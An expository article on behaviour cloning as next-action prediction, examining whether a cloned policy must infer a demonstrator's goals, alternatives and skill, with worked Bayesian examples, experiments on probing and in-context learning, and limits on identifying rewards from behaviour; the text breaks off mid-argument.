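# Behaviour cloning as next-action prediction: what a policy must learn about human goals and skill

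## Behaviour cloning and the claim about what it must learn

Behaviour cloning is a machine-learning method that teaches a program to act by having it predict recorded behaviour. Engineers record someone doing a task, such as driving a car, and split the recording into pairs. Each pair contains a situation, such as the camera image at one instant, and the action the person took in it, such as how far they turned the wheel. A learning algorithm then fits a rule that predicts the action from the situation. Once the predictions are good enough, the engineers use them to steer the car.

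The demonstrator is the person whose actions are recorded. The policy is the rule fitted to that record, and it gives a probability to each action in a given situation. The record doesn't label the driver's destination, the other routes the driver considered, or the driver's skill. Several prominent researchers nevertheless argue that a policy can predict people well only by inferring such things.

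### How the training scores a prediction

Most modern behaviour cloning scores a policy by its log-loss, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the action the demonstrator took:

$$L(\pi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log \pi(a_t \mid h_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, and $h_t$ is the history of observations and earlier actions that the policy receives as input. The loss uses natural logarithms, so its unit is the nat. A policy that gave the driver's action probability 0.8 has a loss of 0.22 nats for that step, compared with 2.30 nats if it gave probability 0.1. Training adjusts the policy to reduce the average loss.

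Suppose 1,000 recorded cars reach a fork, and 700 go left. A policy that always assigns 70% to left and 30% to right has an average log-loss of 0.61 nats. The loss rises to 0.69 if it assigns 50% to each, and to 1.39 if it assigns 99% to left, because it then gives only 1% to the turn that 300 cars took. The loss is lowest when the policy's probabilities match the true frequencies given what it can see.

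Those frequencies include mistakes. The formal set-up in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) allows the demonstrator's policy to be any policy, including a bad one. If one driver in twenty misses a turning, the policy with the lowest log-loss assigns a 5% probability to missing it.

### Early clones: a van and a flight simulator

The best-known ancestor of these systems is ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes the first version, which had no human demonstrator. A program drew 1,200 artificial road scenes, and the network was trained to output, for each one, the turn that would bring the van to the centre of the road a short way ahead. It then drove the real van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through woods on the campus.

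In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau then trained a network on a person's driving. It learns to predict the driver's current steering direction from a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, and about five minutes of driving is enough to train it. Its 30 output units represent steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. Pomerleau fitted them to a bell-shaped curve centred on the driver's choice, which can be read as a probability density over directions.

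Learning from a person created a new problem because a competent driver stays in the middle of the road. The recordings never show how to get back there, so a network that strays a little encounters situations its training didn't cover. This difference between the situations met in training and those met in use is called distribution shift. Pomerleau addressed it by shifting each camera image sideways in software, seven steps to each side, and correcting the target steering direction to match.

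The 1989 network also came close to learning a shortcut, a regularity in the data that predicts the right answer without reflecting the reason for it. One of its inputs indicated whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image, and one of its outputs had to indicate the same for the current image. Since the answer rarely changes from one image to the next, the network could have scored almost perfectly on that output by copying the input, without using the current image. Pomerleau prevented this by setting that input to random values early in training.

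The other early test used flight simulators. Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, describe how Sammut and others logged three people flying 30 simulated flights each, about 90,000 control events in all. A program that learns decision trees turned the logs into rules such as "if the nose is low and the plane is moving, pull back on the stick". The resulting autopilots could fly the whole plan from take-off to landing. They flew very smoothly, apparently because pruning the trees removed the pilots' stray corrections. But an autopilot could fail entirely in a situation outside its training data. Bain and Sammut attributed this to its lack of any representation of goals, since its rules linked situations to actions without including what the actions were for.

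Bain and Sammut's answer was to learn two sets of rules from the same logs. One set gives the goal, such as the pitch the plane should have at a given height and distance from the runway. The other gives the effects of the controls, so that the program can look up which stick movement produces that pitch. For take-off, this method, called GRAIL, needed 65 lines of code, compared with 221 for the older kind of clone. It had not yet managed a landing, and they wrote that they still had to show that it was more robust.

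The experimenters helped the older clones a good deal with goals. They gave the pilots a flight plan, divided every log into the plan's seven stages, and wrote by hand the code that determined which stage the plane had reached. They also fitted a separate clone to each pilot, because one person may hold a steady altitude with the throttle and another with the elevators. The experimenters therefore supplied two latent variables, the purpose of each stretch of flight and the identity of the pilot, which shape the actions but are missing from the record of them. The modern claim is, in effect, that a large network trained on unsorted data will recover such variables without this human work.

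### Text as a record of actions

Language models train on data that nobody has sorted in this way. Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). If the text so far is the situation, the next token is the action and the human author is the demonstrator, this training is behaviour cloning with the log-loss. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) calls next-token prediction a special case of behaviour cloning, and Foster and colleagues treat it the same way. The blog post *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* also applies the idea to prompting, describing someone who prompts GPT-3 to behave like an agent as running a clone of all the demonstration-like text in its training set.

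The form is the same, but two differences affect what evidence from text can show about driving or robots. The demonstrator changes with every document, usually without a label, so working out who is writing can improve a language model's predictions much more than identifying the pilot can improve those of a clone trained on only one. Authors also often write down their aims, while a steering log never states that the driver is looking for somewhere to park.

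### The claim and its advocates

The full claim is that a policy must learn the demonstrator's goals, alternatives and skill to predict their actions well. Their alternatives are the other actions open to them and what they would have done with another goal. Their skill is how reliably they pick actions that serve the goal.

If a car slows down and drifts towards the kerb because the driver wants to park, the next action is to stop. Parking is a more likely explanation when the lane ahead is free, because the driver had no other need to slow down, as they would behind a bus. If the driver is a learner, the drift may be unintentional, in which case the next action is to jerk the wheel back towards the middle.

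Goals and skill are hard to separate in such a case. An observer who assumes competent driving will conclude that the learner wanted to be near the kerb. Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, in *GRAIL* (a different method from Bain and Sammut's), describe the same problem in existing programs for recognising goals. Most assume that the actor behaves almost optimally, and they are less accurate when the actor does not.

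People make these inferences about one another all the time, which probably explains much of the claim's appeal. In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe model this ability by having the observer assume that the actor is rational and infer which goal would have made the observed actions sensible. But imitation does not always require inferring goals. Verma and Rao note in *Goal-Based Imitation as Probabilistic Inference over Graphical Models* that children begin by copying simple body movements and only later imitate what they think the other person is trying to do. A cloned policy could in principle keep copying actions without ever inferring the goals behind them.

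Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, made the boldest form of the claim in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it, which for human text includes people's thoughts, feelings and ideas. He extended this to skill, saying that a good enough predictor, trained only on ordinary people, should be able to guess what someone of far greater mental ability would do. To do this, the network would need to have learned something like a scale of ability along which it could extrapolate.

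Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the most recent statement of the claim in *The Persona Selection Model*, and say the idea is not original to them. Their example is a story completed by a language model trained only to predict the next token. Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants too, and he writes a lukewarm reference. They argue that continuing such a story requires modelling both characters' beliefs, intentions and desires. They may be right, but both characters' goals are explicit in the story, so it is a weak test of whether a model can infer an unstated goal.

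Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe* (2019) goes furthest in arguing that an imitator would learn to compare alternatives. People choose by planning, which involves comparing options, so a flexible model biased towards simple explanations should learn an approximate planner rather than a giant table of situations and responses. Krueger worries that the copied planner would be dangerous because it would be slightly wrong. Cohen and Hutter's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025) rejects that conclusion. In the talk *How Not To Destroy the World With AI* (2023), Stuart Russell raises the separate worry that an imitator might adopt people's goals as its own, like a robot that wants to drink the coffee itself.

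In robotics, *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) adds alternative actions to the training data instead of relying on plain cloning to supply them. These are actions close to the demonstrated ones that the teacher could have intended but did not show.

### Andreas's two theses

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, defends the more careful claim that language models sometimes, rather than necessarily, infer approximate and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the agent behind a text while predicting the next word. Andreas also argues that these representations, once formed, affect the model's predictions in the way that an author's state of mind affects what the author writes. Andreas adds that the supporting experiments show representations of limited aspects of belief or desire, useful for particular tasks, and no general-purpose representation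 of either.

Both theses concern what a network contains and does, and the training objective alone cannot settle them. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* argues that predicting human text is harder than being a human. Paul Christiano made a similar point to the one here in a comment on the essay, replying that even if Yudkowsky is right, the loss function does not settle how a model does its most useful thinking.

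### Three questions to keep apart

The claim that prediction forces understanding runs together three questions, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. Does inferring the demonstrator's goal, alternatives or skill lower the prediction loss?
2. Does the trained network represent the result of that inference?
3. Does the network use that representation to choose its actions?

How much a policy can lower its loss by inferring goals is partly a mathematical question. At the fork described earlier, a policy that knew each driver's destination could reduce its log-loss from 0.61 nats to almost zero, so 0.61 nats is the most it could gain there by inferring the destination. Where the road has no fork, knowing the destination doesn't lower the loss, so training doesn't favour inferring it. An experimenter can measure the gain by training one policy with the goal supplied, or with a longer history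 that reveals it, and another without, then comparing their losses on new recordings. Even when the gain is large, a policy may achieve it through a shortcut. If drivers bound for the left-hand road change lanes a kilometre early, a policy can achieve nearly the whole 0.61-nat reduction by learning that cars in the left lane go left, without any notion of a destination.

Researchers use probes to find out what a network represents. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a quantity from the network's activations. Andreas gives an example using a made-up encyclopedia with three kinds of author. Some believe one set of propositions, A; some believe another set, B; and some believe everything in both, even where A and B contradict each other. Each article lists ten propositions from a single unnamed author. Andreas trained a small network to predict the next token on 10,000 such articles,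 then fitted a linear probe to its activations at the fifth token. The probe identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy on new articles.

That figure is about as high as possible. If the two sets are equally large and share nothing, and each token is one proposition, then one in sixteen articles by an author who believes everything will, by chance, open with five propositions from the same set. Nobody could distinguish these articles from a one-sided author's, so a perfect reasoner would be right 97.9% of the time.

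A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network's activations, but the network may not use it to produce its output. To test whether it does, researchers intervene by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes as expected. Andreas set the network's starting state to the average state from A-type articles, and the network then produced A-type propositions 89% of the time. This is good evidence that the network's predictions depend on what it represents about the author. The intervention was imprecise, though, because it replaced the entire starting state, including anything else that happens to differ between the articles. The encyclopedia experiment also tests only beliefs, because its writers have no goals and do not vary in skill.

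An experimenter can also test whether a policy uses the goal without looking inside the network, by finding situations in which the shortcut and the goal predict different actions. Suppose roadworks close the left lane before the fork, so that every car arrives on the right. A policy that had learned only the lane rule will send everyone right, including drivers who have followed signs to the left-hand town for the past hour, whereas a policy that had inferred the destination from those signs should still send those drivers left. The two policies would have nearly the same log-loss on ordinary recordings, where the lane and the destination almost always agree.

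## Theory: when predicting an action requires inferring goals, options and skill

### The best prediction is an average over possible demonstrators

At the closed lane, the signs that a driver had followed for an hour helped to predict the next turn because they revealed the destination. Probability theory shows when a history helps in this way. Let $s$ be the present situation, $h$ the earlier situations and actions, and $\theta$ (theta) the demonstrator's goal and skill taken together. The probability of the next action $a$ always obeys

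$$P(a\mid s,h)=\sum_\theta P(a\mid s,h,\theta)\,P(\theta\mid s,h).$$

Suppose also that $\theta$ includes everything about the demonstrator that lasts from one step to the next. Anyone who had $\theta$ and the present situation could then learn nothing more about the next action from the history. The first factor becomes $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, the policy of a demonstrator with that goal and skill, and

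$$P(a\mid s,h)=\sum_\theta \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,P(\theta\mid s,h).$$

The best prediction is an average of what each kind of demonstrator $\theta$ would do, weighted by how probable that kind is given the history. Bayes' rule updates the weights after each recorded action. It multiplies the weight of each $\theta$ by the probability that such a demonstrator would have acted that way, then divides by the total so that the weights sum to one.

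Training by log-loss favours this average over every other prediction. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, write the expected loss of any predictor $Q$ as the loss of the averaging predictor plus a penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log Q(a\mid s,h)]=\mathbb{E}[-\log P(a\mid s,h)]+\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)\big].$$

The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far $Q$'s probabilities are from the right ones and is zero only when the two agree. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, make the same connection for recordings of an expert, where the hidden variables are the task and the expert's intentions. (They also show that it can break down once the model acts for itself and treats its own actions as evidence.)

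Good prediction requires inference about the demonstrator in this sense. The requirement determines the probabilities that the best policy outputs but not how a network arrives at them, a point Christiano also makes in his reply to Yudkowsky. Feder and Urbanke acknowledge this limit in their own experiments: "Agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation."

The derivation also depends on the assumption about $\theta$. A tourist who visits each museum in a city once won't return to the one they have just left. The history shows which museums remain, so it helps predict the tourist's next visit even when their goal and skill are already known. A lower loss with a longer history therefore doesn't by itself show that goal inference caused the improvement.

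### How much the history can be worth

Adding the history to the present situation as an input lowers the best achievable loss by $I(A;H\mid S)$, the mutual information between action and history given the situation. This is the average amount, in nats, by which the history reduces uncertainty about the action.

Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014), in *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, justify using mutual information to measure how useful extra information is. They require that the extra information never look more useful when the outcome is replaced by a summary that keeps everything the outcome reveals about that information. With three or more possible outcomes, mutual information is the only measure of benefit that meets this requirement, up to a constant factor. With two outcomes, measures based on other loss functions also meet it.

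When the assumption about $\theta$ holds, the history can affect the prediction only by way of $\theta$, and two limits follow:

$$I(A;H\mid S)\le I(\theta;H\mid S)\qquad\text{and}\qquad I(A;H\mid S)\le I(A;\theta\mid S).$$

The history can improve the prediction by no more than it reveals about the demonstrator, and by no more than the demonstrator's goal and skill matter for this action.

### Where alternatives and skill enter

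The average needs a policy $\pi_\theta$ for each kind of demonstrator. The usual choice is a rule of noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality:

$$\pi(a\mid s,g,\beta)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,Q_g(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta\,Q_g(s,a')\big)}.$$

Here $Q_g(s,a)$ is how well a person with goal $g$ can expect to do after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and the sum is over every action available to them. $\beta$ (beta) represents skill, and *Human irrationality* (2021) calls it the rationality constant. When $\beta$ is zero, the person chooses uniformly at random. In the limit as $\beta$ goes to infinity, they always choose the best action.

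The available alternatives affect an action's probability through the denominator. Suppose the right road is better than the wrong one by one unit of $Q$. An expert with $\beta=2.94$ takes it with probability 0.95, and a novice with $\beta=0.41$ takes it with probability 0.6. If there is a second wrong road, as bad as the first, these probabilities fall to 0.90 and 0.43, although nobody's goal or skill has changed. If a barrier closes every road but one, everyone takes that road with probability 1, so an observer learns nothing from their choice about where they want to go.

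Other goals enter the calculation through Bayes' rule. A left turn is evidence for a destination on the left only to the extent that people going elsewhere would have been less likely to turn left. The other actions available and what the person would have done with another goal are both "alternatives", but they enter the calculation in different places.

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) use the rule to interpret many kinds of human behaviour, including switching a robot off. Someone who presses the off switch could have done nothing, so the robot can learn from the press. In a demonstration, the set of options is every course of action the person could have shown, and nobody writes that set down. Jeon and colleagues warn that an observer who assumes the wrong set may draw the wrong conclusion about what the person wants. For example, an observer who doesn't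 know about the barrier will overestimate how much the turn reveals about the person's goals.

Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives the Boltzmann formula from two conditions. Better actions must be more probable, and the ratio between the probabilities of any two actions must depend only on the difference in their value, regardless of which other actions are available. With at least three actions, only the exponential form satisfies both. Pitis presents these as conditions on how an artificial agent should choose, so the proof is not evidence that people choose this way.

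The condition on ratios fails when some options are near-copies of others. In Pitis's example, a language model chooses among eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases. The rule gives those ten a combined 91% of the probability. The same would happen to a driving policy whose list of actions had ten slightly different left turns and one right turn.

People's mistakes also follow patterns that the rule leaves out. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that random noise can't account for all the ways people act suboptimally, and that inferring their values accurately requires richer models. A driver with an outdated map takes the same wrong turning every morning, which no value of $\beta$ describes well.

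Most networks that choose among a fixed set of actions end in a layer of this form because their probabilities have to add up to one, so the denominator doesn't show that a cloned network compares alternatives. Any policy that gives every action some probability fits the rule perfectly if $\beta$ is one and $Q$ is the logarithm of the policy itself. We can learn something about a person from the rule only when $Q$ comes from a goal. Even then, as Pitis notes, choices determine only the product of $\beta$ and the scale of $Q$, so an expert who hardly cares about the outcome can look like a beginner who cares a lot.

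### A traveller at a row of junctions

A small example shows how strong the pressure to infer goals and skill can be. A traveller comes to one junction after another and goes left or right at each. The goal lies to the left or to the right throughout, with equal probability. The traveller is equally likely to be an expert, who moves towards the goal with probability 0.95, or a novice, who does so with probability 0.6. The best achievable losses for the next move are:

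| What the predictor receives | Loss in nats |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.693 |
| One earlier move | 0.600 |
| Two earlier moves | 0.558 |
| The skill, but not the goal | 0.693 |
| The goal, but not the skill | 0.533 |
| Both the goal and the skill | 0.436 |

With no history, the next move is equally likely to be left or right. After one left, the traveller is an expert heading left with probability 0.475, a novice heading left with probability 0.3, a novice heading right with probability 0.2, and an expert heading right with probability 0.025. Averaging their behaviour, weighted by these probabilities, gives a 0.7125 probability that the next move is left. After two lefts, that probability is 0.798. After one left and one right, it returns to 0.5 because the two goals are again equally likely, although the traveller is now probably a novice.

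Seeing two earlier moves therefore lowers the loss by 0.136 nats. The reduction can't exceed the 0.42 nats of information those moves give about the traveller, or the 0.257 nats that complete knowledge of the traveller would save, and it is well below both. Knowing the traveller's skill doesn't lower the loss by itself here, but it helps the policy judge how much weight to give the goal when predicting the next move.

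A simpler predictor tracks only the goal and assumes that everyone has average skill and so moves towards the goal with probability 0.775. After two lefts, it gives left a probability of 0.732 instead of 0.798, which raises its expected loss by about 0.012 nats. After one left and one right, it gives 0.5, the same as the full predictor. Averaged over all histories of two moves, it achieves about 94% of the possible gain. A network in training therefore gets most of its improvement from learning to infer the goal, and the pressure to learn skill as well can be weak.

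The benefit of inferring skill grows with the length of the history. Once a traveller has made many moves, the goal is nearly certain, and the goal-only predictor's loss settles at 0.533, compared with 0.436 for the full predictor. Training on long recordings by many people should therefore encourage a policy to infer skill much more than training on short clips does.

### When the "must" fails

By this argument, a policy does not need to infer anything about its demonstrator if there is only one, with one fixed goal. The prior then puts all its probability on a single $\theta$, so the network can learn a fixed rule that reflects the person's aims and habits, without having to distinguish that person from anyone else. The flight-simulator clones in the previous section were in this position because researchers fitted a separate clone to each pilot.

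The history may also be redundant because the goal is visible. If an indicator light shows which way a driver will turn, the current image contains most of what an hour of earlier signs would add. Ortega and colleagues point out that observations often contain enough information to identify the task. A policy trained on such data may well use the goal to choose its actions, but it gets the goal from the scene rather than inferring it from behaviour.

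A policy that receives no history can't use past actions, however informative they are. For this case, *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles* (2020) gives the formula $\sum_c p(c\mid s)\,\pi_c(a\mid s)$, the average that results from cloning a mixture of policies without recording which policy $c$ was acting. *Simultaneous Policy Learning and Latent State Inference for Imitating Driver Behavior* (2017) derives a similar average for drivers with a hidden state that stays constant through the trajectory, and criticises the standard cloning objective for not accounting for that state's effect. At the junctions, a policy without history never improves on 0.693 nats. On a real road it does a little better, because the current situation, such as the lane the car is in, partly reflects past actions.

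Some networks are too small, or trained too briefly, to find the best predictor. Feder and Urbanke tested this with transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each symbol in their data stood for a pair of values produced by two independent processes. The code that matched pairs to symbols changed with every sequence, so the network had to work out each time which symbols belonged together. The researchers measured how much higher the network's loss was than that of a predictor with full knowledge of the source.

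After 1,024 symbols, two-layer networks had an extra loss of 0.143 and 0.134 bits per symbol in two runs, close to the 0.124 bits of a predictor that ignores the pairs. Eight-layer networks reached 0.040 bits, against 0.038 for the exact Bayesian calculation. They also had more training, so size, training or both could explain their lower loss. The comparison shows that a network can learn the data's surface statistics well and still miss the hidden structure that would improve its predictions.

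### Predicting well without separating goal from skill

A policy can also reach the lowest possible loss without representing goal or skill explicitly. In the junction example, the next move depends only on how many lefts and rights came before it. A table that stores one probability for each pair of counts, and nothing about destination or competence, predicts exactly as well as the full Bayesian calculation. It gives the probability of going left as 0.5 before any moves, 0.7125 after one left, 0.798 after two lefts, and so on.

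The traveller behaves like a coin that comes up left with probability 0.95, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.05. Transformers are very good at learning to predict such coins. Feder and Urbanke trained one network on coins whose probability of landing on one side was always 0.2 or 0.8, and another on coins of every bias. On the first kind of coin, the specialised network saved 2.293 bits over 256 predictions compared with the other network, and the exact calculation gives 2.290. The specialised network was accurately inferring a hidden cause, the coin's bias, which involves no goals.

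*Computational Mechanics* groups together all histories that lead to the same probabilities for the future, and calls each group a causal state. A predictor needs to remember only which group its history belongs to. *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series* adds that the predictor's states are not, in general, the same as the hidden states of the process that produced the data. The predictor's states are sets of histories, and a history may never be enough to determine the hidden state of the process.

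With richer data, it is harder to keep such a table free of anything like skill. If the traveller makes a second journey with a new goal, the first move is again equally likely to go either way, but an expert then repeats it with probability 0.905 and a novice with probability only 0.52. To predict the repeat well, a policy must retain how consistent the traveller was on the first journey and discard which way they went. This consistency behaves much more like skill, because it stays useful after the goal has changed. This suggests that recordings in which the same person pursues several goals are the best place to look for a separate representation of skill.

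Perfect prediction requires a joint belief about goal and skill, because watching the traveller makes the two dependent even if they were independent at the start. After two lefts, the goal is on the left with probability 0.886 and the traveller is an expert with probability 0.635. Multiplying the two gives 0.563 for an expert heading left, but the correct figure is 0.633. A predictor that kept the two beliefs separate and multiplied them would give left a probability of 0.749 instead of 0.798, a loss of 0.007 nats.

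Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) studied this trade-off between compact and exact beliefs in *Transformers learn factored representations*. They trained networks on data from five hidden processes, combined into a single symbol at each step. Tracking the joint state of all five processes takes 242 dimensions of a network's activations, while tracking them separately takes 10 in total. The networks ended up using about 10 when the processes were independent given the symbols. When they weren't, the networks still learned to track the processes separately first, which lost some accuracy, and only gradually added dimensions to recover it.

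A transformer may therefore separate goal from skill because of its architecture and training, even where the lowest loss requires tracking them jointly. That would support the claim that trained policies represent goals and skill. However, each of the five processes in the experiment produced its own part of every symbol, whereas a person's goal and skill shape the same action and may be much harder to separate.

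Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) come closer to recordings of behaviour in *Beliefs in feedback*. They trained transformers to predict two simple automata that reacted to each other's outputs. A linear probe recovered at least 99.2% of the variance in the correct Bayesian belief about each automaton's memory. When they replaced the network's belief about one automaton with a belief from a different sequence, the predictions changed as they should have, closing about 98% of the gap to the target. This is good evidence that the network uses these beliefs as well as representing them, though the method didn't work for all the processes they tried.

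Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any process with two streams of data can be described as two agents reacting to each other. Anyone looking for agents inside a predictor therefore can't treat the fit of such a description as evidence that agents produced the data. They also found that recording the behaviour more coarsely can destroy the neat separation between beliefs. Driving logs are coarse in this sense because they usually contain the steering angle but not what the driver was looking at.

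### Xie and colleagues: reading a prompt as inference

The best-known application of the averaging formula is to language models. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) used the formula to try to explain in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. For example, if the prompt pairs Albert Einstein with German and Mahatma Gandhi with Indian, and then names Marie Curie, GPT-3 continues with Polish, even though nobody trained it specifically to learn from examples.

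They suppose that every training document has a hidden concept $\theta$, such as "short biography", which governs how one word leads to the next. Predicting the document well means working out the concept. A prompt then works in the same way, and the model's answer is

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_\theta P(\text{output}\mid\theta,\text{prompt})\,P(\theta\mid\text{prompt}).$$

(The original has an integral in place of the sum.) This is the formula for demonstrators with "concept" in place of goal and skill.

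Prompts don't look like training documents. A biography may go from a person's name to their nationality to their occupation, but it doesn't jump from one person's nationality to another person's name, as a prompt made of examples can. Xie and colleagues model each concept as a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between unseen states and emits a word at each. They prove that with enough examples the best predictor still identifies the right concept, provided that the evidence each example gives for that concept over every other concept outweighs the error introduced by the unnatural joins between examples. Longer examples make the right concept easier to identify. The proof assumes that the language model has fitted its training data exactly, so the result is about the text rather than the behaviour of any actual network.

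They therefore trained small networks on artificial documents built from five concepts. The networks learned from examples in the prompt, and improved with more and longer examples. They did not learn from the prompt when the training documents all had the same concept, which matches the theory's prediction for a single demonstrator. They also failed when the prompts came from concepts absent from training. That is some evidence against Sutskever's suggestion that a predictor trained on ordinary people could extrapolate to someone far more able, but it is weak because five unrelated concepts give a network no scale along which to extrapolate.

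On the version with 50 distinct words, a 12-layer transformer reached a loss of 1.33 on new documents and answered 81% of prompts correctly. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads its input one step at a time, had a slightly worse loss of 1.35 but answered 96% correctly. Two policies with nearly equal prediction losses can therefore differ considerably in how well they infer a hidden cause in unfamiliar conditions.

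Later experiments with known sources mostly support the Bayesian account. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) found that a transformer trained on a mixture of tasks closely tracked the exact average over tasks, and with more examples approached a predictor that had the right task from the start. Feder and Urbanke checked whether the theory also predicts a network's mistakes, which is more convincing evidence than a low loss alone. They scrambled the symbols so that the structure the network had learned no longer applied, and calculated that the exact Bayesian predictor's loss would stay at 2.237 bits per symbol. The transformer's loss was 2.309.

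The evidence for full-sized language models is less favourable. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites work which found that they violate the martingale property. An exact Bayesian predictor has this property when the order of the examples doesn't matter. Adding an example sampled from its own predictions to the prompt leaves its next prediction unchanged on average, because the sample contains no new information. The averaging formula is probably best read as an ideal that language models approach to different degrees in different settings.

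### General agents contain world models

A theorem from 2025 is easy to mistake for a proof of the claim about demonstrators. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works. The agent in the theorem receives a goal as an input and chooses actions to reach it. The goals are sequences of up to $n$ steps, possibly with a choice between two sequences, and the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. Its policy then determines the probability $P$ of every transition in the environment with an error of at most

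$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition with probability 0.5, goals of up to 51 steps and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most 0.105.

In the proof, the agent is given a choice between two goals that exclude each other, and its first action shows which goal it is more likely to achieve. Enough such choices narrow down the transition probability. Richens and colleagues also prove that this fails for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, because such an agent can act optimally even if its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities. They assumed a deterministic agent that sees the full state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed both assumptions.

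The theorem is about deriving a model of the world from a policy and its known goal. Richens and colleagues contrast this with planning, which derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and with inverse reinforcement learning, which derives a goal from a policy and a world model. Inferring what a demonstrator wants is inverse reinforcement learning, which the theorem doesn't cover.

Using the noisily rational rule to infer a goal requires $Q_g(s,a)$, which depends on what each action leads to, so a predictor that inferred goals this way would need some model of the environment. But a policy could model the environment without inferring goals. For example, it could encode exactly where every road goes without representing where a particular driver is heading.

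A low prediction loss also doesn't guarantee that the theorem applies to a clone. The theorem requires competence at many goals, and a clone that predicts bad drivers perfectly will drive badly. If a clone is competent enough, the theorem shows that its policy encodes a model of the world, but Richens and colleagues stress that they have not proved that the agent uses this model to plan.

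## Theory: what demonstrations cannot settle about goals and skill

### Many rewards fit one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning expresses a person's goal as a reward function, which assigns each action in each situation a number for how much the person values it. Researchers have known from the start that behaviour doesn't determine this function uniquely. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. A reward of zero everywhere always belongs to that set, because it makes every policy equally good.

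A noisily rational demonstrator reveals more, since the frequency of each choice shows how strongly they prefer it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out which rewards remain possible for a demonstrator of this kind who also plans ahead. They all have the form

$$r(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\mid s,a\big].$$

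Here $\alpha$ is the amount of randomness in the person's choices ($1/\beta$), $s'$ is the situation that follows, and $\gamma$ is the weight the person gives to the future. $V(s)$ is how good it is for them to be in situation $s$. We can learn $\pi$ from recordings, but not $V$. For any values of $V$ we pick, the formula gives a reward under which the person would behave exactly as recorded.

Suppose a driver turns left at a fork on 88% of mornings, and the left road leads to a bakery. With $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ both equal to 1, the driver must prefer turning left by about two units. They may enjoy the left road and have no interest in bread, or they may find the roads equally pleasant and value the bakery at two units. If the bakery moves to the right road, a driver who likes the left road will still turn left 88% of the time, while one who wants bread will turn right 88% of the time. A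 clone trained on recordings from before the move can reach the lowest possible loss without any information about which driver it has copied.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that someone who infers a reward only to imitate a person better doesn't need the true one. The true reward is needed to know the person's motives, and the claim that cloned policies work out what people want is a claim about motives.

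### A rational driver, an anti-rational driver and a bare rule

The bakery example assumes that we know how the driver turns wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a reward plus a planner, a function that takes in a reward and produces a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. They also assume the observer knows the person's policy perfectly, so further recordings would add nothing.

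Take a driver who always turns left at the church and right at the bridge. At least three pairs of reward and planner produce this behaviour:

| Explanation | Reward | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 for left at the church and right at the bridge, 0 for other turns | Takes the turn with the highest reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 for left at the church and right at the bridge, 0 for other turns | Takes the turn with the lowest reward |
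| Bare rule | 0 for every turn | Ignores the reward and turns left at the church and right at the bridge |

The same trick works on a realistic account of a person. For any planner $p$, define an opposite planner $-p$ by $-p(R)=p(-R)$. Then $-p(-R)=p(R)$, so someone with the opposite planner and the opposite reward behaves identically. Even if a psychological theory of the driver includes every bias, a second theory with the driver's likes and dislikes reversed therefore predicts the same behaviour.

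The traveller at the row of junctions also had such a twin. An expert heading left goes left with probability 0.95, and so does a confused traveller who wants to go right but moves towards the goal only 5% of the time. If we relabel every traveller this way, all the probabilities in that example stay the same. We could infer the goal only because we had assumed that nobody does worse than chance.

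It is natural to object that the anti-rational driver is a contrived explanation, and that a preference for simple theories should rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the reward and planner. Their argument has two steps:

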